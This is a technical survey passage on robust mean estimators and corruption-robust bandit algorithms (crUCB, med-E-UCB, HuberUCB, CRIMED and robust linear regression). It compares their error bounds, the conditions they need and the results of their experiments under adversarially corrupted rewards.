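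Computing time and memory matter because a bandit algorithm updates its estimates after every pull. According to *Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012), the median of means needs order log(1/δ) memory and log log(1/δ) time per update, while Catoni's estimator must store every reward. Huber's estimator needs a pass over all the data at each update, so its total computing time grows with the square of the run's length, although Basu and colleagues also give a faster sequential approximation.

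| Estimator | Breakdown point | What to know or set in advance | Computing cost | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1/2 | Nothing | Stores all rewards; order log n time per new reward if kept sorted | Symmetric rewards, with many values near the middle |
| α-trimmed mean | α, below 1/2 | α ≥ ε | Stores all rewards; one sort, order n log n | Roughly symmetric rewards |
| α-shorth mean | α, with a theorem for α < 1/3 | α ≥ ε | As above, plus one pass | False rewards far from the honest ones |
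| Median of means | About 1/(2N) for blocks of N | Number of blocks, usually from δ | Order log(1/δ) memory | Skewed or heavy-tailed rewards, very few false ones |
| Huber | 1/2 for fixed β, with a theorem for ε < 1/5 | β, and so a robust estimate of σ | Stores all rewards; order n per estimate | Finite variance; allow for bias if skewed |
| Catoni (logarithmic) | 0 | δ and an upper bound on σ² | Stores all rewards; order n per pass | Heavy-tailed rewards, none of them false |

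The table covers only the estimate. To build a confidence margin around it, the learner also needs a bound on the spread of the honest rewards, even if it uses the median.

### Sampling error and corruption error

The error of a robust estimate has two parts. Sampling error comes from randomness in the uncorrupted rewards and shrinks toward zero as more data is collected. Corruption error comes from the manipulated rewards and persists as long as they make up the same share of the data.

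Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, prove a bound that shows both parts. They assume only that honest rewards have a finite variance σ², and let an attacker who knows the procedure change any share ε of the data. Their version of the trimmed mean uses half of the rewards to choose a lower and an upper cut-off. It then averages the other half, after moving any value outside the cut-offs to the nearer one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

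|estimate − μ| ≤ c · σ · ( √ε + √(log(1/δ)/n) )

where c is a constant. The term with n is the sampling error, and four times as many rewards halve it. The term √ε is the corruption error. With ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.01 the two terms are equal at about 115 rewards, and from then on additional data helps less and less.

The theorem is a better guide to how the error scales than to how much to trim. It sets the share to cut at each end to 8ε + 12 log(4/δ)/N, where N is now the number of rewards in each half. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000, this is 47%, which leaves little more than the median. If ε is above 1/16, the share to cut at each end is more than half, which is impossible.

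For sub-Gaussian rewards, whose tails are thin, Lugosi and Mendelson improve √ε to ε√(log(1/ε)). At ε = 0.01 that reduces the factor from 0.1 to about 0.02. Niss and Tewari give bounds with explicit constants for the plain trimmed and shorth means, which a designer can insert directly into a UCB rule. For any t ≥ n and ε ≤ α, each holds with probability at least 1 − 4/t²:

- trimmed mean, α < 1/2: error ≤ σ/(1 − 2α) · ( √(4 log t / n) + 4α√(6 log t) )
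- shorth mean, α < 1/3: error ≤ σ/(1 − 2α) · √(4 log t / n) + σ(6α − 8α²)/((1 − 2α)(1 − α)) · √(6 log t)

In a bandit algorithm, t is the current round. The trimmed mean and the shorth mean have identical sampling terms, and only these terms contain n. With α = 0.1 and t = 1,000, the corruption terms are 3.2σ for the trimmed mean and 4.6σ for the shorth mean.

These figures are far above the error a designer should expect because the proofs treat each reward that causes trouble as if it were as extreme as the largest honest reward in the sample. This is also why the corruption terms grow with t. Agrawal and colleagues calculate the exact worst case for the median when honest rewards are Gaussian and each reward is false with probability ε. The corruption error is at most σΦ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This bound is 0.07σ for ε =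 0.05, 0.14σ for 0.1, 0.32σ for 0.2 and 0.97σ for 0.4. An attacker can push two arms in opposite directions, so a learner can reliably separate them only if their gap is more than twice this bound.

No estimator can eliminate the corruption error, because an attacker can make two different arms produce the same data, as Altschuler and colleagues showed with evenly spread rewards. The √ε in the finite-variance bound is unavoidable for the same reason, but here the attacker exploits rare, large uncorrupted rewards. Lugosi and Mendelson consider an arm that gives a reward of σ/√ε with probability ε/2, −σ/√ε with probability ε/2, and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.04, the reward is 5σ in 2% of rounds and −5σ in another 2%, so the mean is 0. If an attacker replaces every 5σ with 0, which takes only half the rounds it is allowed to corrupt, the data look like those of an uncorrupted arm with a mean of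 −0.1σ. An estimator gives the same answer for both arms, so it is wrong by at least 0.05σ for one of them. Making ε four times as large doubles this minimum error.

### Skewed rewards

The median estimates the point with half of the rewards on either side, which equals the mean if the distribution is symmetric but usually differs from it otherwise. Agrawal and colleagues use the median for Gaussian rewards because it has the smallest worst-case bias of any robust estimator of the centre of a symmetric distribution. If rewards are skewed, an algorithm that compares arms by their medians can choose the wrong one even without an attacker.

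Suppose a shop compares two offers. With offer A, nine customers in ten spend 1 and the tenth spends 21, so the mean is 3. With offer B, everyone spends 2. The median, the 20% trimmed mean and the 20% shorth mean for A are all 1, because they give the large purchases no weight. A shop using any of these estimates would choose B and earn 1 less per customer on average. The rare large purchases make offer A better, but the estimators treat them like false values.

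The median of means handles this case well. A block of ten customers typically includes one large purchase and averages 3, so with many blocks the median of the block averages is also 3. Averaging within blocks makes the distribution more symmetric before the median is taken. But blocks of ten have a breakdown point of only 5%, and more strongly skewed rewards need larger blocks, which lower the breakdown point further.

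Huber's estimator can also recover the right value if β is large enough. With β = 24, four times offer A's standard deviation of 6, no honest purchase reaches the cap and the estimate is 3. But this β lets each false reward count for up to 24, so if 5% of the records are large negative numbers, the estimate drops to about 1.74 and offer B comes first again. The shop also cannot set β from the median absolute deviation, which is 0 because most customers spend exactly the same amount.

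### Heavy tails are not corruption

Statisticians developed several of these estimators for heavy-tailed rewards, where very large values are rare but genuine. The empirical mean is unreliable on such data even without an attacker. If the designer knows only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for the empirical mean is an error of σ/√(nδ). With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, this bound is σ, compared with 0.47σ for the median of means and about 0.12σ for Catoni's estimator.

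Bubeck and colleagues brought robust mean estimation to bandits by replacing the empirical mean in UCB with the median of means, Catoni's estimator or a truncated mean, which counts a reward as 0 if it exceeds a threshold. If the rewards have finite variance, the regret has the same order as for thin-tailed rewards. *Data-Driven Upper Confidence Bounds with Near-Optimal Regret for Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2024) uses a resampled version of the median of means that doesn't require knowing a bound on the tails in advance. Both works assume that every reward is genuine.

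This assumption affects the tuning. Genuine extremes carry information about the mean and become easier to average out as n grows, so a good estimator for heavy tails limits them less as data accumulates. The truncated mean's threshold grows like √t when the variance is finite. For Huber's estimator on heavy-tailed data without corruption, Basu and colleagues cite β ≈ σ√n as a good choice. But if a constant share ε of the rewards is false, each can shift the sum by up to β, and the estimate moves by roughly εβ, which grows with the amount of data. With ε = 0.05, this error is about 0.5σ after 100 rewards and 5σ after 10,000. Catoni's shrinking scale a also makes the error grow, even with a bounded influence function.

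Experiments agree with the calculation above. Basu and colleagues tested algorithms on three arms with heavy-tailed rewards and true means of 0.1, 0.95 and 1. False rewards were centred on 100 for the two worse arms and −1,000 for the best. The UCB versions based on the median of means and on a Catoni–Huber estimator, both tuned for heavy tails, had logarithmic regret without corruption but linear regret with it. Guan and colleagues also found that Catoni's version of UCB failed when an attacker could falsify each reward with a constant probability. Each paper was proposing a competing algorithm, but the calculation predicts the same failure.

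The median of means can still work with a constant share ε of false rewards if the block size depends on ε instead of δ. With blocks of 1/(8ε) rewards, at most an eighth of the blocks contain a false one. Roughly another quarter may have means more than 2σ√(8ε), or about 5.7σ√ε, from the true mean by chance. The remaining blocks are a majority, so the median is also within that distance. For ε = 0.01, each block has 12 or 13 rewards.

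For Huber's estimator, β must stay bounded as n grows. According to Basu and colleagues, the remaining corruption error is then at most 2βε/(p − ε), where p is the probability that an honest reward lies within β/2 of its mean. Skewness adds a bias of at most 2σ²/β. A larger β raises the corruption error and lowers the bias, and the two roughly balance at β = σ/√ε. With ε = 0.01, this gives β = 10σ and a total of about 0.41σ, again of order σ√ε. If the designer knows that honest rewards are Gaussian, the median's corruption error at the same ε is at most 0.013σ, which is a good reason to check the shape of honest rewards on trusted data before choosing an estimator.

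## Building the estimate into a bandit algorithm

The simplest way to make UCB robust is to replace the empirical mean in its index with a robust estimate and change nothing else. Kapoor, Patel and Kar (2019), in *Corruption-Tolerant Bandit Learning*, did this with the median. Their algorithm, RUCB-MAB, pulls the arm with the highest value of

median of arm a's rewards + √( ω log t / nₐ )

where t is the current round, nₐ is the number of times the learner has pulled arm a, and ω is a constant that sets the width of the margin. According to Niss and Tewari, its guarantee covers Gaussian rewards and requires the false rewards to be bounded, although the designer doesn't need to know the bound. If false rewards can be arbitrarily large, the algorithm fails.

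### How one false reward defeats the median

Suppose the better of two arms has a mean of 1 and the other has a mean of 0. An attacker can corrupt each reward with probability 0.1, and subtracts 1,000 from the better arm's reward whenever it can. The learner starts by pulling each arm once. With probability 0.1, its only reward from the better arm is then about −999.

The median's breakdown point of 1/2 does not help here, because all of this arm's data is false. With ω = 4, the margin for one pull is about 6 at round 10,000, so the arm's index is about −993, while the rival's index stays near or above 0. The margin grows with t, but it reaches 1,000 only after e^250,000 rounds. In practice the learner never returns to the best arm, and it loses 1 unit of reward in every remaining round.

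The second pull is just as risky, because the median of two rewards is their average. The chance of a false reward in the first two pulls is 19%. Even if only the first pull mattered, the expected regret would be about 0.1 × T, which is linear in the number of rounds. Guan and colleagues describe this failure and attribute it to a lack of exploration. The median would discard the false reward if the learner collected a few more rewards from the arm, but the false reward prevents the learner from collecting them.

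### crUCB: trimming, with a cap on each arm

Niss and Tewari's crUCB (contamination-robust UCB), also from 2019, allows unbounded false rewards and any sub-Gaussian honest rewards. The learner pulls each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest value of

trimmed or shorth mean of arm a + σ₀/(1 − 2α) · √( 4 log t / nₐ )

The designer supplies α, an upper bound on the share of false rewards, and σ₀, an upper bound on the spread of the honest ones. This margin covers only the sampling error. For the corruption error, the theorem instead limits how much corruption there can be. With the trimmed mean it requires

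ε ≤ α ≤ Δ_min / ( 4(Δ_min + 4σ₀√(6 log T)) )

where Δ_min is the gap between the best arm and the second-best. Rearranging this condition shows that it keeps the corruption error of each arm below a quarter of the smallest gap. An attacker who lowers the best arm and raises its rival can therefore remove at most half of the gap. For the shorth mean, a 9 replaces the inner 4. Under either condition, the regret in true rewards is at most 8σ₀√(KT log T) + 15 Σₐ Δₐ, the same order as for ordinary UCB without corruption.

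The algorithm does not protect against a false first reward. The attack model rules one out because it limits false rewards to a share of at most ε of each arm's rewards at all times.

The condition on α is very strict. With Δ_min = 1, σ₀ = 1 and T = 1,000, α can be at most 0.93% for the trimmed mean and 0.42% for the shorth mean. At 0.93%, the first 107 rewards of every arm would have to be uncorrupted. The regret bound is also too loose to be informative at this scale. With five arms, four of which have a gap of 1, it is about 1,550, but a learner that never pulled the best arm would have a regret of only 1,000. Niss and Tewari also give a bound for any α below 1/4, which adds a term of order ασ₀T/(1 − 4α). With α = 0.1, this is about 0.17σ₀ per round, before constants and logarithmic factors.

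Their simulations go far beyond these limits. They used five arms and 1,000 rounds, about the number of students in a large university class, with ε at 0.05 or 0.1 and α equal to ε. The rewards imitated ratings from 0 to 10, with a mean of 9 for the best arm and 8 for each of the other four. Each reward was false with probability ε, so an arm could receive more false rewards than the per-arm cap allows. The false values lowered the best arm's average and raised the others'. The results are averages over ten trials.

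Corruption only slightly affected both versions of crUCB. They did better than ordinary UCB and EXP3, an algorithm for rewards that an adversary chooses in every round. They also beat EXP3++ and Tsallis-Inf, which are designed to work for both random and adversarial rewards. RUCB-MAB could do about as well as crUCB. These results are encouraging for settings where the corruption comes from careless ratings, but the theorem doesn't explain them, and Niss and Tewari acknowledge that their simulated attacker uses little of the power their model allows.

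Another simulation put all the false rewards at the beginning, and every algorithm tested did badly, though Tsallis-Inf and EXP3++ recovered somewhat. Lykouris and colleagues had already warned that UCB bases most of its decisions on a few early observations, and trimming does not change that. If 5% of 1,000 rewards are false and come first, five arms start with about ten false rewards each and no genuine ones. A trimmed mean with α = 0.05 can discard ten low values only once the arm has 200 rewards, and the arm's low estimate gives the algorithm no reason to pull it another 190 times.

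Niss and Tewari knew of only one algorithm designed for such an attack, BARBAR by Gupta and colleagues. It works in long phases and never completely drops an arm. Niss and Tewari left it out because 1,000 rounds are too few for it to finish a phase and update its estimates, so it would have chosen arms at random throughout. They call early attacks on short runs an open problem.

### Scheduled exploration: med-E-UCB and med-ε-greedy

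Guan and colleagues (2020) kept the median but made the learner return to every arm on a fixed schedule, however bad the arm looks. Their attacker gets a chance to corrupt each round with probability ρ, independently of the learner's choices, and can then change the reward by any amount. The algorithm, med-E-UCB, divides the run into blocks of G rounds:

1. At the start of the run, pull every arm b log G times, rounded up.
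2. At the start of each later block k, pull every arm just often enough to bring its number of scheduled pulls to b log((k + 1)G), rounded up.
3. In all other rounds, pull the arm with the highest median plus √(ω log t / nₐ), as in RUCB-MAB.

With b = 4 and G = 1,000, the learner begins with 28 pulls of each arm. It adds three more in the next block, two in the one after that, and then fewer and fewer. By round 100,000 the schedule has required 47 pulls per arm. With ten arms this is 470 pulls, or about 0.5% of the run.

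The first 28 pulls already make an accidental failure unlikely. An attacker needs at least 14 false rewards to ruin the median of 28. If ρ is 0.125, the probability of getting that many is less than two in a million, compared with 12.5% when the learner relies on a single pull. If ρ is 0.3, it is about 2%, and later scheduled pulls can still correct the arm's estimate.

The guarantee depends on quantiles of the honest rewards. For some s larger than ρ, the (1/2 − s) quantile of the best arm must lie above the (1/2 + s) quantile of every other arm. If gₐ is the distance between these two quantiles for arm a, the expected regret is at most

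Σₐ Δₐ · [ b log(2T) + 4ω log T / gₐ² + 2 + 2π²/3 ]

summed over the inferior arms. The term with b is the cost of the schedule. The term with ω is the usual cost of UCB, with the gap between means replaced by the smaller gap between quantiles. Both are logarithmic in T, even though the number of false rewards grows in proportion to T. A second theorem bounds the regret of individual runs by order log T + 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

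For Gaussian rewards, the theorem requires ρ < Φ(Δ_min/(4σ)) − 1/2, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This condition again keeps each arm's corruption error below a quarter of the gap. If the gap equals σ, ρ can be as high as 9.9%, about ten times the limit for crUCB. Part of the difference comes from the weaker attacker, who cannot choose which rounds to corrupt, and part from a tighter analysis of the median.

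A simpler algorithm from the same paper, med-ε-greedy, needs no separate schedule. (The ε in its name refers to random exploration, not contamination.) After c pulls of each arm, it picks a random arm with probability cK/t in round t, and otherwise the arm with the highest median. Each arm therefore receives about c log T random pulls, and the regret is again logarithmic. Unlike the theorem for med-E-UCB, the theorem for med-ε-greedy doesn't require a minimum density of rewards near the median, but c has to be large enough for the median to become reliable.

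Guan and colleagues simulated ten arms with means of 2, 4, and so on up to 20 and a standard deviation of 1, in 20 trials of 100,000 rounds each. In each round, with probability 0.125 or 0.3, the attacker drew a number between 0 and 1,800, then subtracted it from the reward if the learner had pulled the best arm and added it otherwise. Only med-E-UCB and med-ε-greedy had logarithmic regret, and med-E-UCB did slightly better. RUCB-MAB, ordinary UCB, ordinary ε-greedy, EXP3 and Catoni's version of UCB all had linear regret. In this setup, the scheduled pulls of med-E-UCB added at most about 4,200 to its regret, whereas a learner that always pulled the second-best arm would have a regret of 200,000.

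The two median algorithms also clearly beat versions of UCB and ε-greedy that use a trimmed mean with α = ρ, probably because chance often produces more false rewards than this α removes. If 16 of an arm's first 100 rewards are false instead of the expected 12 or 13, three false rewards remain after trimming. These rewards are so large that three would typically shift the average by about 9, more than four times the smallest gap.

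As with crUCB, the simulations use settings that the theorem does not cover. For these arms, the theorem allows ρ up to about 0.19, but some runs used 0.3. Even at 0.125, it requires b to be at least 453 and ω at least 119, while the experiments used 4 for both. With b = 453, the schedule would take up more than half of the 100,000 rounds.

Guan and colleagues also tested the algorithms on real radios. A transmitter and a receiver chose among five channels near 1.2 GHz while a jammer interfered with probability 0.125 or 0.3. The reward was the ratio of signal to noise plus interference, with means of 41, 37, 35, 31 and 28 decibels and a variance of 1. Jamming lowered it to between 5 and 10 decibels. Each run had 2,000 rounds, one every two seconds. Both median algorithms had logarithmic regret and eventually chose the best channel every time, while RUCB-MAB and the algorithms based on the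 mean did worse.

The algorithms ran on real equipment in this trial, but the attack was milder than in the simulations. The jammer hit whichever channel was in use, not just the best one. Even at 0.3, the average falls to about 31 decibels for the best channel and 28 for the next, so their order stays the same. The jamming mainly adds noise, with a standard deviation of about 15 decibels on the best channel.

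Scheduled exploration works because false rewards arrive at random. An attacker who can choose which rounds to corrupt would corrupt all 28 initial pulls of the best arm. The median then recovers only when honest rewards outnumber false ones, which takes at least 57 pulls. The learner now returns to this arm only on schedule. These pulls are rare, which limits the reward lost to exploration but means the arm reaches 57 pulls only after about 1.2 million rounds. In general, recovery takes about G² rounds, because the number of scheduled pulls grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the pulls means squaring the rounds.

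### HuberUCB: heavy tails and skewed rewards

The median can rank arms wrongly if their rewards are skewed. Basu and colleagues (2022) address this with HuberUCB, which requires only that honest rewards have a finite variance. Its index for arm a is

Huber's estimate + margin + bₐ

where bₐ is a bound on the bias due to skewness. It is zero for symmetric rewards and can be set to 2σ²/β otherwise. If the learner has pulled the arm n times by round t, the margin is

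( 2σ√(log t / n) + 2β log t /(3n) + 2βε̄√(2 log t / n) + 2βε ) / ( p − √(log t / n) − ε )

with ε̄ = √( (1 − 2ε) / log((1 − ε)/ε) ), and p the probability that an honest reward lies within β/2 of its mean. Unlike crUCB's margin, this one includes the corruption error, in the term 2βε, which does not shrink as n grows.

The margin is valid only after a minimum number of pulls, which grows like log t. Until an arm reaches that minimum, the algorithm sets the arm's index to infinity, so the learner has to pull it. This has the same effect as the schedule in med-E-UCB. For Gaussian rewards with β = 4σ and ε = 0.05, the minimum at round 10,000 is about 93 pulls per arm. Basu and colleagues explain that a minimum of this kind is unavoidable, because with n rewards a robust estimator cannot give a useful bound whose failure probability is far below e⁻ⁿ.

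If rewards are symmetric and β = 4σ, the number of pulls of an inferior arm is logarithmic in T as long as Δ(p − ε) > 32σε. When the gap is small compared with σ, the bound is of order

log T · σ² / ( Δ(p − ε) − 32σε )²

so corruption has the effect of shrinking the gap. For Gaussian rewards with a gap of σ, ε must be below 2.9%. At ε = 0.05 the gap would have to exceed 1.77σ. The constants are also large. Over 10,000 rounds, the simplified bound allows at least 3,900 pulls of each inferior arm, however wide the gap is.

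SeqHuberUCB, the faster version from the same paper, recomputes Huber's estimate only when the number of rewards n is a power of two. In between it starts from the last full estimate H and uses

H + Σ_new ψ(xᵢ − H) / (number of rewards within β of H)

where ψ is Huber's capped influence function and the sum runs over the rewards since the last recomputation. After 1,000 pulls of one arm, the original method has gone through about 500,000 values, while the full recomputations of the sequential method have covered 1,023. The sequential version still has to store all the rewards, and its regret bound is about three to four times higher.

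Besides the earlier heavy-tailed test, Basu and colleagues ran one with skewed rewards, using the same false rewards and 100 repetitions. The honest rewards followed Pareto distributions with means of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.57. HuberUCB and SeqHuberUCB had logarithmic regret after a short linear phase of forced exploration, while EXP3 and the two versions of UCB for heavy tails again failed under corruption. SeqHuberUCB's regret stayed close to HuberUCB's except on the Pareto rewards at high corruption.

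A test with rewards of 0 and 1 is harder to interpret. The two best arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.97 and 0.99. At ε = 0.03, the false rewards changed the observed shares of 1s to about 0.971 and 0.960, so the worse arm looked better. Any estimator that treats both arms alike would rank them by these shares and choose the wrong one. For HuberUCB, Basu and colleagues set each arm's β to a tenth of its true standard deviation. The better arm has the smaller standard deviation, so the setting reveals which arm is better. A designer who doesn't know the standard deviations in advance should not expect Huber's estimator to correct for false clicks.

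### The smallest gap that can be learned

The conditions on ε differ widely between these algorithms. For Gaussian rewards with a variance of 1, the most corruption that any algorithm could tolerate is known exactly. An attacker defeats every algorithm if it can make two arms with different means produce identical data.

Suppose one arm's honest rewards have mean 0 and density f₀, and another's have mean Δ and density f₁. Each reward is false with probability ε, so the observed density of an arm is (1 − ε) times its honest density plus whatever the attacker adds. The attacker can add density anywhere but cannot remove any. If both arms have the same observed density, it must therefore be at least (1 − ε) times the larger of f₀ and f₁ at every point.

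To the left of the midpoint Δ/2, f₀ is larger, and to the right f₁ is larger. The area under each of these pieces is Φ(Δ/2). A probability density has a total area of 1, so the attack is possible exactly when

2(1 − ε) Φ(Δ/2) ≤ 1, or Δ ≤ 2Φ⁻¹( 1/(2(1 − ε)) )

Agrawal and colleagues (2023) prove the same formula and call the right-hand side the minimum distinction gap. This gap is twice the median's worst-case corruption error, or about 0.28 for ε = 0.1 and 0.64 for ε = 0.2. These values are for unit variance and scale in proportion to σ.

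Below this limit, more data does not help. Suppose two arms have a gap of 0.2 and ε is 0.1. The attacker can make the data look the same whichever arm is better, so over 10,000 rounds every algorithm loses at least 1,000 in reward in one of the two cases. However, a learner that confuses only arms this close together never loses more than 0.28 per round.

### CRIMED: reaching the limit

CRIMED, the algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues propose, works for every gap above this limit and any ε below 1/2. It assumes that the rewards are Gaussian with a known variance and that ε is known. The false rewards can be unbounded, and their distribution can change over time.

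The algorithm relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence each observation provides, on average, for distinguishing one distribution from another. Agrawal and colleagues use a pessimistic version, kl_ε(x, y), which is the smallest divergence an attacker can achieve between arms with means x and y by choosing the false rewards of both. It is zero if the means differ by no more than the minimum distinction gap (written Δ_ε here).

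After a number of initial pulls of each arm, CRIMED finds the highest median, Med\*. It then computes an index for each arm:

Iₐ = nₐ · kl_ε( Medₐ − Δ_ε, Med\* ) + log nₐ

and pulls the arm with the *lowest* index. The first term is the evidence that arm a is worse than the leading arm, and is zero for the leader itself. An arm gets another pull if there is little evidence against it or if the learner has rarely tried it. The shift by Δ_ε compensates for the attack. By raising one arm's median and lowering the other's, an attacker can bring the two closer by at most Δ_ε, and subtracting Δ_ε restores the true gap in that worst case.

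As T grows, CRIMED pulls each inferior arm about log T / kl_ε(μₐ, μ\*) times, where μ\* is the best arm's mean. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, against the worst-case attacker, no algorithm that performs well on all such problems can do better in the long run. HuberUCB matches its lower bound only up to constants, and only when gaps are small.

CRIMED's index also limits the damage from a false first reward. However far apart two arms are, an attacker can mix a share ε of each arm's rewards into the other's, so kl_ε is never above (1 − 2ε) log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.76 when ε = 0.1. If the best arm's first reward is −1,000, its index is therefore at most 1.76. The leading arm's index exceeds that once that arm has been pulled six times, and the learner soon tries the best arm again. In RUCB-MAB, the same reward would lower the index by 1,000.

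Without corruption, an algorithm can rule out an inferior arm in almost no pulls if the gap is very large. The same ceiling prevents this when rewards are corrupted. At ε = 0.1 and T = 10,000, the lower bound is about five pulls per inferior arm, however large the gap.

For their proof, Agrawal and colleagues require many initial pulls, about 110 per arm for T = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. They believe only the proof needs these pulls, and they also tested a version of the algorithm, CRIMED\*, that starts with one. The ceiling alone does not make a single initial pull safe. With ε = 0.1, three false rewards among the best arm's first five can corrupt its median and raise its index to as much as 5 × 1.76 + log 5, or about 10.4. At that value, the learner would not pull the best arm again in a run of 10,000 rounds, because the leading arm's index is at most log 10,000, or about 9.2. If false rewards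 arrive at random, the chance of at least three among the first five is about 0.9%, but an attacker who chooses the rounds can cause the same failure with only three false rewards.

The experiments compared CRIMED, CRIMED\*, HuberUCB and IMED, the non-robust algorithm on which CRIMED is based. They used three arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with 10,000 rounds, 100 repetitions and ε = 0.01. In a mild setting, the false rewards were close to the true ones and left the order of the averages unchanged. In two harsher settings, they were centred on 10 for the worse arms and −20 for the best. They followed a Gaussian distribution in one of these settings and a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, in the other. IMED had linear regret in both harsher settings. The other three algorithms had logarithmic regret in all settings, and both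 versions of CRIMED did better than HuberUCB.

An ε of 1% is a modest test for an algorithm whose theory covers values up to almost 50%. The best of these arms can be identified for ε up to about 7.4%, so the experiments do not test the difficult range.

The table compares the algorithms on Gaussian rewards when the smallest gap equals σ. For crUCB, ε caps each arm's share of false rewards, and the attacker chooses the rounds in which they occur. For the other algorithms, ε is the probability that a reward is false.

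| Algorithm | Estimate | Protection against false early rewards | Largest ε the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUCB-MAB (2019) | Median | None | No guarantee for unbounded false rewards |
| crUCB (2019) | Trimmed or shorth mean | None; the per-arm cap excludes them | 0.93% or 0.42%, for T = 1,000 |
| med-E-UCB (2020) | Median | Scheduled pulls, about b log t per arm | 9.9% |
| HuberUCB (2022) | Huber, β = 4σ | Infinite index until an arm has enough pulls | 2.9% |
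| CRIMED (2023) | Median | Initial pulls, and a ceiling on the evidence from each reward | 27.7% |

For rewards known to be roughly Gaussian, CRIMED has the strongest guarantee, while med-E-UCB is easier to program and does not need the exact variance. HuberUCB is the only one of the five designed for heavy-tailed or skewed rewards. None of them is safe against an attacker who can concentrate false rewards on the best arm's first pulls.

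### Finding the best arm instead of limiting regret

Best-arm identification is the problem of finding the best arm in as few pulls as possible, regardless of losses along the way. A laboratory comparing drug compounds faces this problem when it wants to find the most effective one with as few tests as possible. The learner pulls arms until it is confident enough to stop, and the arm it names must be the best with probability at least 1 − δ.

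Altschuler and colleagues' algorithms look for the arm with the highest median. Mukherjee and colleagues object that the highest median and the highest mean can belong to different arms, and that the earlier theory excludes rewards of 0 and 1. They look for the highest mean among sub-Gaussian arms, using the trimmed mean. Even with unlimited data, they can estimate each mean only to within a distance U, which depends on ε and σ. They therefore assume that the best arm's mean exceeds every other arm's by more than 2U, the counterpart of the smallest learnable gap.

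The SE-CBAI algorithm pulls every remaining arm once per round and permanently drops an arm when its trimmed mean is below the highest by more than twice the confidence margin. The G-CBAI algorithm concentrates on the arms that are hardest to separate. It compares the leading arm with the rival whose confidence interval reaches furthest into the leader's, and pulls whichever has the wider interval. It stops when the intervals no longer overlap.

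Both algorithms also require a minimum number of pulls per arm before they eliminate an arm or stop:

(2/α²) · log(1/δ)

With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 600 pulls per arm, or 3,000 for five arms. It falls to 150 per arm with α = 0.2, because a small trimmed share takes more data to estimate reliably. Trimming more than necessary can therefore shorten an experiment if the gaps are wide, although it discards more uncorrupted rewards. G-CBAI also pulls every arm at least √t times by round t, far more than the logarithmic number in med-E-UCB, but here extra pulls of a bad arm only lengthen the experiment.

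SE-CBAI needs this minimum because a few false rewards at the start could otherwise make it eliminate the best arm permanently, as can happen in ordinary active arm elimination. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that for small δ the number of pulls G-CBAI needs is within a constant factor of the best possible, while SE-CBAI may need more by a logarithmic factor. In their experiments, which include data from content recommendation and drug testing, both algorithms did better than earlier methods for contaminated rewards. However, they assume an oblivious attacker, which fits laboratory errors better than a competitor who wants a particular drug to do badly.

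## Robust regression when rewards depend on context

The algorithms so far estimate each arm's value from that arm's past rewards. An online shop with thousands of products, where the best choice also depends on the visitor, would never collect enough rewards per arm. In a linear contextual bandit, the learner can use rewards from one action to estimate the rewards of others. In each round the learner receives a set of available actions, each described by a feature vector x of d numbers, such as a product's price and the visitor's age. The expected reward of an action is θ\*·x, where the d unknown weights in θ\* are the same in every round.

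The learner estimates θ\* by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a small penalty λ on large weights:

θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σᵢ xᵢrᵢ, where V = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ

The matrix V records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. The uncertainty about an action is u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x), which is large if the learner has seen few similar vectors. OFUL, the linear counterpart of UCB, picks the action with the highest θ̂·x + β·u(x), where β sets the width of the margin. Without corruption, its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors. If every action has its own coordinate, θ̂ is essentially a list of empirical means, so corrupted rewards can distort it as easily as they distort a mean.

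### Why a median per arm no longer works

A median needs several rewards from the same arm. *Globally-convergent Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Regression Problems* (2020) gives products on a shopping site and stocks in a trading system as examples of settings where the set of arms may be infinite and only some are available at any time. If the features also describe the visitor, the same feature vector may never appear twice, so there are no repeated rewards to take a median of.

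When the set of actions is fixed and finite, the learner can still pull the same action repeatedly. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) proposes an algorithm that works in phases, pulling each selected action many times and averaging its rewards before fitting θ. An attacker then has to corrupt many pulls to shift one average. But the learner can't repeat actions this way when the available actions change every round, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*.

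A false reward does the most damage in a direction where the learner has little data. For example, with λ = 1 and two actions, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), suppose the learner has pulled a 99 times but has never pulled b, a new product. If the learner pulls a next and an attacker changes the reward by c, the estimated value of a moves by c/101. If it pulls b instead, the same change moves the estimated value of b by c/2, about 50 times as much.

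Suppose θ\* = (0.5, 0.8), so b is better. On the first pull of b, the attacker lowers the reward from 0.8 to −9.2, and the estimate for b becomes −4.6. For 10,000 rounds and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the standard β is about 6.3, which gives b a margin of 4.4 and an index of about −0.2. The index of a stays near or above 0.5, so the learner never tries b again while a is available. A false first reward defeats UCB in the same way, and the 99 rewards from a do not prevent it here.

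The danger is smaller when contexts naturally vary enough to cover every direction. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that under this condition even a greedy learner, which does no deliberate exploration, is robust to attacks with a limited budget.

### Robust regression when chance picks the false rewards

Replacing the squared error in the fit with Huber's loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, can fail to make the regression robust. Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2021) show why in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*. They use Huber's contamination model, with an attacker who sees the context, the action and the history. They assume that expected rewards lie between −R and R and that the noise σ is much smaller than R.

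Let R = 100, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, and suppose the only feature equals 0.01 in almost every round and −1 in about one round in a thousand. By corrupting the common rounds, an attacker can shift Huber regression's predictions there by roughly 0.1. The fitted weight is then off by about 10, and so are the predictions in the rare rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that every convex loss has this weakness, which matters for tasks such as controlling a robot arm, where a few rare states may be catastrophic.

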